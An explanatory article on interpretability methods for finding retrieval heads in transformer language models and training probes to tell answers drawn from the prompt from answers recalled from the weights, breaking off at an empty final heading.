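# Using probing classifiers to find retrieval circuits in language models, and what such probes cannot show

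## Retrieval, circuits and probes

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model trained to predict some property of a text from a language model's internal activations. One such property is where the language model got its answer. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt which states that Mike Tyson is a firefighter and paramedic in New York, and then asks what he has worked as. A model whose training text covered Tyson could plausibly answer "firefighter", from the prompt, or "boxer", from its training.

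A language model can take an answer from the text of the prompt, which is called contextual retrieval, or produce it from what its weights, or parameters, learned in training, which is called parametric recall. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) counts as parametric knowledge whatever the model answers about a subject without help from the prompt, even if the answer is false. If a model names Paris as the capital of Italy, that is parametric knowledge. To tell the two sources apart, the paper uses prompts that contradict what the model learned, so that the answer shows which source the model used.

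That test needs the contradiction because if the prompt had called Tyson a boxer, the answer "boxer" would fit both sources, and nobody could tell from the text alone which one the model had used. This matters in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system searches for documents and pastes them into the prompt. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) points out that errors in such systems often occur because the model ignores the document, not because the search was bad. A probe can help identify which source the model used, provided the activations differ between the two cases even when the answers do not.

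### From the prompt to the answer token

The language models in question are transformers. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector of numbers for each one, its embedding. The embedding is the first entry in a running sum called the residual stream. There is one such sum at every token position. Each layer of the model computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so that after the last layer:

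final stream = embedding + all attention-head outputs + all MLP outputs

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this way of describing a transformer. The residual stream does no processing, and the components pass information to each other only through it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a component adds stays in the sum unless a later component removes it.

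Attention heads move information from one token position to another. Working at position i, a head computes a query vector from the stream at that position and a key vector from the stream at each position up to and including i. It takes the dot product of the query with every key, scales the results, and passes them through the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. These shares are the attention weights a(i, j). The head then transforms the stream x(j) at each position with a value matrix V, mixes the results according to the weights, and transforms the mixture with an output matrix O:

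head output at i = O · Σⱼ a(i, j) · V · x(j)

The model adds this vector to the stream at position i. Researchers say that the head "attends to" the positions with large weights, "reads" from them and "writes" to position i. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of positions is separable from the choice of what to move. The attention weights determine the positions, and V and O determine what is moved. A retrieval head is an attention head that moves the answer from an earlier position in the prompt to the position where the model generates it. On the Tyson prompt, such a head would have to attend to "firefighter" from the last position and also write a vector that favours the token "firefighter". A large attention weight alone does not show that the head writes such a vector, since V and O might carry over only the fact that the token is a noun.

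The other main component of a layer is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the MLP's neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a lookup in a memory of keys and values. Each neuron has an input vector that detects a pattern and an output vector that the MLP adds to the stream in proportion to the neuron's activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that heads mainly route information between positions, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts. This division is only a tendency, so "firefighter"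 may not always come from heads, or "boxer" from neurons. Kahardipraja and colleagues place some factual knowledge in attention heads as well.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream at the final position into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Because matrix multiplication distributes over a sum, the logit of "firefighter" is also a sum, with one share from each head, one from each MLP and one from the embedding. Researchers call a component's share its direct contribution. A head can also affect the logit indirectly by changing what later components compute.

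Layer normalisation complicates this a little because it rescales the stream before each component and before the unembedding. Barez and colleagues note that, for a fixed input, the rescaling is close to multiplication by a single common factor, so the sum still holds. But the factor depends on the whole stream, so an experimenter who multiplies the output of one head also slightly changes how much every other component contributes.

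The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If z(t) is the logit of token t, then

probability of t = exp(z(t)) / Σᵤ exp(z(u))

where the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. Every token has the same denominator, so it cancels when one compares two tokens, and the difference between two logits equals the difference between the two log probabilities. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) gives this as the reason for measuring a model's preference by logit differences.

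An invented example shows why the choice of measure matters. Suppose "boxer" and "firefighter" are the only two tokens, with logits of 2 and 1. Their probabilities are then 73% and 27%. A head that adds 1 to the logit of "firefighter" raises its probability by 23 percentage points, to 50%. A head that adds 1 to both logits leaves both probabilities unchanged. If "firefighter" had started at a logit of −4, adding 1 would have raised its probability only from about 0.25% to 0.67%. A component can therefore add just as much to an answer token's logit and barely change its probability.

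The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the stream at an intermediate layer to show which tokens would score highest if the computation stopped there. Researchers can also apply the matrix to a single head's output to score how strongly that head promotes "firefighter". Barez and colleagues warn that intermediate activations may not be in a format suited to the unembedding matrix. They also warn that the tokens recovered from an activation may play no part in the model's computation.

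Neurons are awkward units for such analysis because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, respond to one recognisable concept. A transcoder learns features in a similar way, but it rebuilds an MLP's output from its input, so its features describe a step of computation and not just the resulting vector.

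### Circuits and interventions

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a given task. Barez and colleagues describe it as a graph whose nodes are heads, MLPs or features and whose edges are the paths along which information flows between them. Elhage and colleagues found a small one, the induction circuit, in two-layer transformers without MLPs. Given the sequence A B C A B, it predicts C. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C contains information about the B before it. At the final B, a head in the second layer relies on that information to attend to the position of C, and raises the logit of C.

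Contextual retrieval in a large model probably depends on earlier steps in a similar way. Before any head can usefully copy "firefighter", earlier steps have to connect "he" with Tyson and identify the question as being about his work. A list of retrieval heads would therefore cover only part of the retrieval circuit, perhaps a small part.

To find out whether a component matters to an answer, researchers intervene on it. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to an average value. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run. Both use the same measure of effect:

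effect = M(normal run) − M(run with the replaced activation)

Here M is a number computed from the output, such as the logit of "firefighter" minus the logit of "boxer". To run a patching experiment on the Tyson prompt, one could write a second prompt that differs only in calling him a teacher, record a head's output on it, and insert that output while the model processes the original. If the model then becomes more likely to answer "teacher", that head was carrying the occupation. Ablating the same head would be a less specific test, because it would also remove whatever the head contributes to both prompts, including anything unrelated to Tyson's job.

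A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it degrades the behaviour. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when the experimenter replaces all activations outside the circuit with those from a reference run. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. Models often have redundant paths to the same output, so ablating a head that contributes to a behaviour can have little effect because another head compensates.

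A drop in the probability of the right answer after ablation does not by itself show that the ablated heads in particular matter, because almost any large disturbance to a model's activations can cause such a drop. A matched-random control applies the same intervention to randomly chosen components, equal in number and from the same layers. If the experimenter intervened on a direction, the control uses a random direction of equal size. Matching the layers is important because heads at different depths have different functions, so a random set of early heads would be a poor comparison for a chosen set of late ones.

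The same reasoning applies to plain measurements. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) measured how strongly four attention heads in a model's first layer attended to the place where a codeword had first appeared, over 200 examples. The heads gave that place 42 to 95 times the attention it would have received if they had spread their attention evenly. Four random heads from the same layer, used as a control, gave it 7 to 14 times an even share. The chosen heads still attended to it much more than the random ones did, but a comparison with even attention alone would have classed the random heads as retrieval heads too.

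### Linear probes

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, sets out the standard arrangement. There is an original model, already trained, which serves only to produce activations. There is a second dataset in which each input carries a label for the property of interest. And there is a classifier that learns to predict the label from the activations. When the classifier is linear and the property has two values, it takes the form

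p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where h is the vector of activations, w is a vector of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In the Tyson case, p could be the probability that the answer came from the prompt. If w·h + b is 0, the probe is undecided at 50%; if it is 2, p is about 88%. The experimenter chooses what goes into h. It can be the residual stream at one layer and one token position, the output of one head, or a list of scores from many heads.

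The vector w also defines a direction in activation space, called the probe direction, and w·h measures how far an activation h extends along it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) calls w·h the probe score and distinguishes it from the probe's accuracy. The score is calculated for a single prompt, whereas accuracy is calculated over a whole set of labelled examples, so a probe with high accuracy can still give the wrong answer about Tyson.

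Training begins with running the model on labelled prompts and recording h for each. The model's own weights stay frozen throughout. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to make the following loss small on average, with y = 1 for examples that have the property and y = 0 for the rest:

loss = −[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

The first term penalizes confident mistakes. The second penalizes large weights, and the experimenter sets its strength, λ. The second term is there because activation vectors often have thousands of dimensions, so a linear classifier can separate a modest set of training examples by chance.

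For that reason, only performance on new examples counts. Brink and colleagues used 64% of their data for training, 16% for validation and 20% for the final test. Their prompts came from Wikipedia, and they made sure that no article supplied examples to both the training and test sets, because a probe might otherwise have scored well by recognising the article.

They report macro-F1, which is calculated by taking the harmonic mean of precision and recall for each class, then averaging over the classes. Precision is the share of the probe's predictions for a class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's examples that the probe identifies. One of their datasets had roughly five parametric examples for every three contextual ones. On such data, a useless probe that always predicted "parametric" would be right 62.5% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.38 because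 it would score zero on the contextual class.

A probe that does well on held-out data shows that the property is decodable, meaning a probe can read it from the activations. Training the probe does not test whether the model's later layers also read it.

### Two ambiguous terms

The literature uses "attribution" for two tasks. Component attribution assigns shares of an output to heads, neurons or features. For example, it might show that a certain head contributed 1.5 to the logit of "firefighter". Ferrando and colleagues call this model component attribution and discuss it alongside input attribution, which assigns the shares to the prompt's tokens. Source attribution labels an answer as coming from either the prompt or the weights. Brink and colleagues call this contributive attribution. Kahardipraja and colleagues distinguish their own use of "attribution" from "answer attribution", which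 means using outside documents to support a response.

A probe on the final residual stream could correctly label the source of every answer without identifying which heads put the evidence there. Conversely, a large contribution to an answer does not show that a head copied anything from the prompt, since a head may contribute heavily to "firefighter" by promoting occupations in general.

"Probe-based circuit" is ambiguous as well. In both of its meanings it is a candidate circuit that someone has picked out with the help of a probe. In one, it consists of the components from which the probe reads the property, for example the twenty heads whose outputs get the largest weights. In the other, it is the computation that produces the probe's score. Palit and colleagues work with the latter, under the name of "probe-specific circuits", and trace the score on a given prompt back through the features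 that gave rise to it. Applied to the same probe, the two can have few members in common, because the heads that a probe reads are the end of a computation that may have begun many layers earlier. (The "probe-circuits" of *Spectral Probe-Circuits* are groups of attention heads that a spectral method picked out, so the similar name is no guide to the method.)

Neither meaning covers what happens between the probed activations and the answer token. A probe on the heads of layer 20 has no access to what layer 21 does with their output, but the later layers and the unembedding turn that output into "firefighter" or "boxer". Even if a probe can predict "retrieved from the prompt" from the output of some heads, those heads may not be the ones that do the retrieving.

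## Finding retrieval heads without a classifier

Several methods find retrieval heads without training a classifier. Some score a head by where it attends or what it writes, and others intervene on heads and measure how the answer changes. These methods are the baseline for probes, which need labelled data and training. If the heads a probe selects affect the answer no more than those selected by a simpler score, training the probe has added little.

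### The copy score

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, coined the term "retrieval head" and proposed a score for finding such heads. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which an experimenter inserts a short statement, the needle, into a long unrelated text and asks a question that only the needle answers. One of their needles recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco. At each step of the model's answer, a head counts as copying if the position it attends to most lies in the needle and holds the same token that the model is generating. The score is then

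copy score = needle tokens that the head copies / all tokens in the needle

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten depths. They also checked that the models could not answer without the needle, since an answer recalled from a model's weights could otherwise be mistaken for copying. They counted any head that averaged above 0.1 as a retrieval head. 3–6% of heads qualified, and 45–73% scored zero.

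A high copy score shows only that a head attends to the right token at the right moment. Ablating the head tests whether the model needs it for retrieval. With some of the retrieval heads ablated, a model mentioned the sandwich from the needle but left out Dolores Park. With all of them ablated, it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead. Ablating the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50 out of 100, while ablating 50 random heads lowered scores much less. Ablating the retrieval heads made little difference when a model answered general-knowledge questions directly, presumably because it was recalling facts stored in its parameters.

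*A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, expresses such a comparison as a single number:

additional drop = mean score after ablating random heads − score after ablating the chosen heads

The random heads are a matched-random control, and the mean covers three draws. A probe-based circuit can be judged by the same number.

*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) applied the copy score to models with fewer but wider heads. It found about as many retrieval heads as in models with more heads, so they made up a larger proportion of all heads. The 3–6% figure therefore depends partly on how many heads designers divide a model's attention into.

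Which heads come out on top also depends heavily on the score. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, measured how much attention a head pays from the question to the document that contains the answer:

question score = (1 / number of question tokens) · Σᵢ Σⱼ a(i, j)

Here i runs over the tokens of the question and j over the tokens of the right document. The calculation does not require the answer, only a label for the document. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 32 heads by this score shared only 8 members with the top 32 by copy score. Zhang and colleagues had selected their heads on 70 examples from a different task, yet ablating them caused almost complete failure on the needle test, and ablating the 32 copying heads did much less damage. The copy score had therefore missed important heads even on the test for which Wu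 and colleagues designed it. (Work on "contextual heads" also starts from attention to relevant text, and then increases it along "focus directions".)

### Heads that change from token to token

Both scores are averages over many prompts, which can hide changes in which heads copy from one step to the next. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the copying criterion to each generation step separately, scoring each head 1 or 0. The needle was a random string, which the model could not have memorised. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of about 13 heads copied at each step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads copied at least once.

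The turnover was measured with Jaccard similarity, the number of heads in both of two sets divided by the number in either. The similarity between the heads active at one step and those active at the next ranged from 0.28 to 0.51 across five models. The similarity between the heads active at a step and the 20 heads with the best average scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.46.

They then ran each generation step twice, first to see which heads were copying and then to generate the token again with those heads ablated. This damaged retrieval far more than ablating the same number of random heads or heads with high average scores. When they ablated the active heads progressively, some of the heads with high average scores began to copy in their place, but accuracy still fell from 1.0 to 0 by the time 20 heads were ablated. The comparison somewhat favours the active heads, because the experimenters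 chose them after seeing which token the model was about to generate.

Lin and colleagues also compared a fixed list of heads with a probe, a small MLP that predicted from the model's final hidden state which heads were attending to the relevant facts. At each retrieval step, the attention of the top five heads determined which parts of the text were visible to the model while it answered questions that required several facts. With heads chosen by the probe, Llama-3.1-8B reached an F1 score of 0.56, against 0.51 with five fixed retrieval heads and about 0.37 with random ones. The probe's heads also scored higher on three other models, by less than 0.02 each time, but on Llama-3.2-3B the fixed heads scored higher, at 0.54 against 0.50. The fixed list was thus a strong baseline, even though it ignores the turnover in retrieval heads.

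### Scoring what a head writes

If the prompt about Mike Tyson had stated only that he puts out fires for New York City, a model could still answer "firefighter", but it could not copy the word from the prompt. A head that attends to "fires" and writes a vector favouring "firefighter" would have a copy score of zero, because the attended token and the generated token differ. A score based on the amount of attention would be positive for this head, but it would be just as high for a head that attends equally to "fires" and writes something irrelevant.

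Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, address this by measuring how much a head's output from each position adds to the answer's logit. (Kahardipraja and colleagues use relevance propagation instead, which passes the answer's score backwards through the network.) If u is the row of the unembedding matrix for the answer token, the contribution from position j is

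c(j) = a(i, j) · u · O · V · x(j)

This is the head-output formula for a single position, projected onto the answer token. In an example from Gema and colleagues, one head has an attention weight of 0.30 on the relevant phrase but contributes almost nothing to the answer's logit, while another has a weight of only 0.08 and contributes 1.3.

Some heads promote a token wherever they attend, for instance because it is a common word. To cancel this out, the method subtracts what a stretch of ordinary text of the same length would contribute:

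score = Σ c(j) over the needle − (needle length / length of the rest) · Σ c(j) over the rest

In the paper's worked example, a 12-token needle in a 3,000-token text contributes 4.7 to the logit. The other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total, or an average of 0.23 per 12 tokens. Subtracting this average from 4.7 gives the head a score of about 4.5 at this step. Without the adjustment for length, the head would appear to get most of its evidence from irrelevant text. The final score is the average over all steps at which the model generated a correct answer token.

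The method was tested on NoLiMa, a benchmark whose questions require the model to understand the needle and not just match words. On these questions, the best head's copy score was 0.03, compared with 0.97 on literal ones. Without ablation, Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the correct answer. Ablating the top 50 heads by logit contribution reduced this to 0.000. Ablating the top 50 by copy score reduced it only to 0.292, and ablating random heads never took it below 0.358. In five of the six models tested, ablating the top 50 heads by logit contribution brought the score close to zero.

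The method selects heads that raise the answer's logit, so ablating them should lower it whether or not they are specific to retrieval. To control for this, Gema and colleagues ablated the heads at the bottom of the ranking, which also contribute strongly to the answer's logit but mainly from outside the needle. Performance stayed near its normal level, so a large contribution to the answer was not enough to make a head important for retrieval.

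They also checked parametric recall, with questions such as which country Paris belongs to, 100 popular questions from a knowledge base, and simple sums. Their measure was

dissociation = relative drop in retrieval − relative drop in parametric accuracy

A value of 1 means that the ablation destroyed retrieval and left the rest intact. Logit-Contribution Scoring reached a higher peak than the copy score in every model, while parametric accuracy stayed near normal. However, none of these questions required a document, so they do not show what the heads contribute when the prompt and the weights suggest different answers, such as "firefighter" and "boxer".

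The advantage over attention is also uneven. Gema and colleagues tested a version that kept the subtraction but replaced c(j) with the plain attention weight. Ablating the top 50 heads it selected reduced Qwen3-8B's score to 0.148. On Gemma-3-27B, ablating 20 heads reduced the score to 0.118 with the attention version and 0.369 with the full method. Their form of ablation may also matter. They replaced each head's query with an average one, so the head no longer chose positions by content but still wrote its output. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026), a study of image retrieval, notes that zeroing a head's output is a stricter test because it removes everything the head writes.

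The method's main limitation is that it counts only a head's direct contribution. If a head writes something that a later MLP turns into evidence for "firefighter", the head's score can be close to zero. Gema and colleagues compared their ranking with activation patching of one head at a time, which also includes indirect effects. The two methods' top ten heads had two in common in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. They therefore advise treating the top heads as important collectively rather than individually.

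### Separating the question from the answer

Patching a whole layer gives more stable results than scoring heads. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) studied 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters on ORION, their collection of 15 retrieval datasets. Every prompt consists of a context and a request, and each request makes sense with any context in the same dataset.

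Their experiment uses two prompts. Suppose the first tells of Ana, a teacher in Lima, and asks for the city, while the second tells of Tyson, a firefighter in New York, and asks for the job. The experimenter runs the model on the second prompt, but at one layer replaces the residual stream at the last token position with the stream from the first prompt. All earlier positions still hold the story about Tyson. The results for Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, depended on the layer:

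| Layer of the replacement | What the model answers | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Before 13 | Second request, second context | firefighter |
| 15 to 16 | First request, second context | New York |
| After 27 | First request, first context | Lima |

An early replacement has no effect, because the later layers still gather both the request and the answer from the second prompt. A late replacement carries over the first prompt's finished answer. The answer "New York" is informative because neither prompt would produce it on its own. By layer 16, the last position represents what to look for but not yet the result, so the later layers carry out the first prompt's request on the second prompt's story. In Pythia-2.8b, they did this as accurately as the model answers ordinary prompts.

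Variengien and Winsor found the same pattern in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task. In each of these, the mixed answer reached at least 70% of the probability the model normally gives to a correct answer. The main exception was a simple pattern-copying task in large models. The effect held even when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, which suggests that the stream represents the meaning of the request rather than its wording.

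This result matters when choosing where to put a probe. At layer 16 of Pythia-2.8b, a probe on the last position could learn what the model is about to look for. If it also predicted that the answer would come from the prompt, it would have to rely on something other than the retrieval itself, because most of the retrieval happens in later layers.

The order of the layers does not extend to individual heads. In Pythia-2.8b, Variengien and Winsor found heads that contributed to the answer when the city was Cusco but not when it was most other cities, so no single set of components did the retrieval on every prompt. This fits the turnover that Lin and colleagues found between tokens, and it means a list of heads from one set of prompts may not transfer to another, whatever method produced the list.

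### The spectral recipe

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* first measures how much a head's output varies, then examines what the head does. In this paper, "probe" means a test task, not a classifier. The prompt states that the secret code is a certain word and continues with some filler, and the language model has to repeat the word when asked. "Probe accuracy" is the language model's own accuracy on that task.

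The recipe has three steps, of which the first is to rank the heads. The experimenter collects a head's output at the question for many prompts, stacks the vectors into a matrix and computes its singular values σᵢ, which measure how far the outputs spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The participation ratio is

PR = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²

PR is 1 if all the outputs lie along one direction and 10 if they spread evenly over ten directions. A head that writes the same output for every codeword has a PR near 1, while a head that fetches the codeword has to write different outputs on different prompts. In a model with 51 million parameters, the PR of four first-layer heads rose from about 2 to more than 20 while the model was learning the task. To rank heads, the recipe adds up each head's PR minus 1 over all of training, which favours heads whose output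 stays varied.

A head's output can vary for reasons unrelated to retrieval, so the next step is an attention screen, which keeps only heads that attend to the relevant position much more than they would if their attention were uniform. The last step is to ablate the remaining heads as a group and compare the result with ablating random heads from the same layers. In the paper's detailed results, ablating the four heads at training step 4,000 cut accuracy from 0.84 to 0.15, though a figure caption gives about 0.96 and 0.20 for the same experiment. Ablating four other heads from the first layer left accuracy at 0.85. Ablating only one of the chosen heads never took accuracy below 0.60, so testing heads individually would have understated their importance.

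The paper repeated the training with six random seeds, and the recipe picked a different set of heads each time. The picks were all in the first layer in one copy of the model and in the last two layers in another. However, one experiment suggests that these copies don't use entirely different heads. Ablating the first copy's four heads in the second copy reduced accuracy from 0.53 to 0.25, about as much as ablating the second copy's own picks (0.27). The random control in that copy covered only the last two layers, so the evidence is incomplete, but the ranking probably missed some heads that mattered.

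The ranking was also less useful in larger models. In Pythia-410M, 11 heads passed the attention screen for induction, and ablating them reduced accuracy on that task to zero. But only 3 of the 11 were among the top 30 by participation ratio. The method therefore depended mostly on the attention screen, which would miss a head whose important attention pattern was not on the experimenter's list.

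Random controls can be unreliable as well. Pythia-1B's normal accuracy on the induction task was 4%. Ablating each of nine random sets of heads gave accuracies from 0.65% to 36%. The author could not explain the increases and recommends using at least five random sets whenever a control has a large or unexpected effect.

### Causal head gating and backup heads

Causal head gating does without both an attention pattern and a list of candidates. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, multiply the output of every head by a gate g between 0 and 1. They freeze the model and adjust all the gates together to minimise

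loss = −Σ log P(correct text | prompt, gates) − λ · Σ σ⁻¹(g)

where σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the sigmoid function, clipped so that the first term dominates. They fit the gates once with a positive λ, which pushes them towards 1, and once with a negative λ, which pushes them towards 0. A head that helps with the task keeps a high gate both times, and a head that interferes keeps a low one. If a head's gate simply follows the push, the head is irrelevant.

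The results varied a good deal between runs. Across ten random seeds and several tasks, 84% of heads in Llama 3 models helped or interfered in at least one run, but on syntax and commonsense tasks, usually fewer than 5% helped in every run. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several overlapping circuits, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. The method also does not show why a head matters. On the Tyson prompt, a head that links "he" to Tyson could get as high a gate as one that retrieves "firefighter". Since no gate exceeds 1, the method also cannot show what amplifying a head would do.

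Overlapping circuits complicate every test that ablates heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) zeroed ten retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL and found that the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits of the lost support for the answer. Just over half of this came from backup components that increased their contributions. Heads that normally reduce support for the answer also reduced it less.

Backup heads are hard to find by ablating one head at a time, because they do little while the main heads are working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compared two ways of ranking heads in GPT-2 small, using eight known backup heads. It scored each ranking by the probability that a backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head, which would be 0.5 by chance. The score was 0.60 when heads were ranked by the effect of ablating each one alone, and 0.94 when they were ranked by how much that effect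 grew after three main heads were removed.

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) deals with redundancy by selecting heads one at a time. It scores each candidate by how much further the answer's log probability falls when that head is ablated along with all the heads already chosen. The paper also tests the effect of adding a head's output, by taking it from a prompt that asks for a fact and inserting it into a prompt with the same context but a different question. If the fact then becomes more probable as an answer, the head's output was carrying the fact, or at least the request for it.

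## Training a probe to tell context from memory

To train a probe for source attribution, researchers need thousands of answers that they already know came from the prompt or from the weights. They get these either by making the two sources disagree or by leaving the model only one source to use.

### Labels from conflicting prompts

*Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* uses prompts that contradict the model's original answers to label where its new answers come from. The experimenter asks the model about a subject, records the answer, then asks again with a prompt that states something false about the subject. An answer that repeats the false statement gets the label "contextual knowledge", and one that matches the original answer gets "parametric knowledge". Any other answer goes into a third category.

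The paper trained probes on several tokens of the prompt and several parts of each layer. The best probe identified the source 87% of the time, and activations from the middle layers were the most informative. As a control, the paper probed the first token of the prompt. A token can't attend to later tokens, so the activations at the first token contain nothing about the rest of the prompt. A probe that did well there would have to be exploiting some quirk of the dataset. The paper treats its result as a correlation between activations and sources. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) applies the conflict design to code generation, where the prompt can contradict what a model learned about programming.

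Brink and colleagues object that this design conflates where an answer came from with how the model resolved a conflict. Every training example contains a conflict, so the probe learns whatever separates prompts where the model followed the context from those where it followed memory. That could be how firmly the model had learned the fact, or how plausible the false statement was. Neither would help much with an ordinary prompt, where the document and the weights may agree or only one of them may contain the answer.

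Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, trained two separate probes on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model answered. One predicted whether the evidence in the prompt conflicted with what the model had memorised. The other used only conflicting prompts and predicted which source the model would follow, the prompt or its memory. In Llama3-8B, the conflict probe was no better than chance in the early layers, began improving around layer 8 and peaked at about 90% accuracy at layer 14. The source probe kept improving until layer 16. Zhao and colleagues infer that the model selects a source after detecting the conflict.

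A gap of two layers is weak evidence for that order, because a probe's accuracy shows where a property is easiest to read, and the model may rely on the property earlier or later. The experiment does support a weaker form of the objection. Conflicting prompts add a strong extra signal to the same layers that a source probe reads. This signal is present whichever source determines the answer, so it cannot separate the two classes by itself, but a probe trained only on such prompts has had no training examples without it.

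### Labels from a single available source

Brink and colleagues built a dataset called AttriWiki to avoid conflicts. They sampled 20,000 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o-mini pick up to three named entities from each passage, leaving out numbers and dates. They then tested whether the target models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, could recall each entity without the passage.

Brink and colleagues tested the model's knowledge of each entity in three ways. One entity, from a passage about the Battle of Evesham in 1265, was King Henry III. In the first test, a character called Alice cannot remember who was king of England at the time, and the model has to complete Bob's reply. The second puts the question to the model directly. The third gives the model the opening of the passage and stops just before the king's name. If the model produced the name in any of the tests, they counted the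 entity as known. They used this lenient rule because a false "unknown" would do more damage than a false "known". With a false "unknown", the model could answer from memory while the dataset recorded the prompt as the source.

The next step leaves only one source for each answer. If the model knows the entity, GPT-4o-mini removes every mention of it from the passage, so the answer has to come from the weights. If the model does not know the entity, GPT-4o-mini keeps its name in the passage and removes a different name, so that both kinds of passage have gaps. Each passage ends with a cue of the form "The [description] is called", which the model completes. This produced 24,000 to 27,000 examples per model.

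Each new target model needs its own probe and its own dataset, because models differ in which facts they have memorized. Adding Qwen cost $2.33 in GPT-4o-mini fees. Running a target model takes about 10 hours on one graphics processor, and training the probe takes under a minute.

However, the design has its own confound, because every parametric example concerns something the model could recall and no contextual example does. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found that models have internal features for whether they recognise an entity, and that these features influence how later attention heads behave. In Gemma 2 2B, heads that extract facts about an entity attend to it more when the model recognises it. A probe could therefore do well on AttriWiki by detecting whether the model recognises the entity, without any information about where the answer came from.

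### Positions, layers and classifiers

Brink and colleagues recorded activations at the first generated token of the model's answer and at the last token of the entity. If the answer is "Henry III", these are the first token of "Henry" and the last token of "III". The last token gives the probe the complete name, but the experimenter can use it only if the answer contains the expected entity. The first token exists for every answer, including wrong ones.

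They compared three classifiers, each of which outputs p, the probability that the answer came from the weights. The simplest, Final-LR, is an ordinary linear probe on the last layer. Layer-LR first blends the activations h(l) from all layers, after scaling each to unit length:

h̄ = Σₗ α(l) · h(l), and p = sigmoid(w·h̄ + b)

The layer weights α(l) are positive and add up to one, and the optimiser learns them together with w and b. Since w·h̄ equals Σₗ α(l) · w·h(l), this probe projects every layer onto the same direction w and takes a weighted average of the resulting scores. It would miss evidence that lies along different directions in different layers.

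The last classifier, Layer-MLP, passes the blend through a small neural network:

p = sigmoid(w₂ · GELU(W₁ · h̄) + b)

The matrix W₁ compresses the blend to 64 numbers, and GELU is a smooth nonlinear function. Layer-MLP also computes its layer weights with sparsemax, a variant of softmax that can set some weights to exactly zero.

At the last token of the entity, the probes reached a macro-F1 of 0.95 to 0.96 on articles they had not seen, with Mistral about one point ahead of the other two models. At the first generated token, they scored lower but still above 0.90. Blending the layers raised the score by 7 to 11 points over using the last layer alone. Replacing the linear classifier with the neural network, Layer-MLP, added only about one point.

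The learned weights α(l) show which layers Layer-LR relies on. At the first generated token, they peaked at layer 16 of 32 in Llama, 19 of 32 in Mistral and 21 of 28 in Qwen. At the last token of the entity, they peaked at lower layers, 14, 14 and 18 respectively. Brink and colleagues suggest that the probe at the last entity token may depend more on the entity's wording, so they ran most of their further tests at the first generated token. The peaks do not show where retrieval happens, because evidence usually stays in the residual stream and a probe may give most weight to a layer well above the one where the evidence first appeared.

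With a single p, a higher score for one source also means a lower score for the other. If p is 0.5, the model may have drawn on both sources or on neither, or the probe may be a poor fit for the prompt. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) instead represents parametric and contextual knowledge in a two-dimensional subspace, so an answer can score high on both. A probe cannot learn to recognise mixed answers from AttriWiki, which excludes them by design.

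### What the text alone gives away

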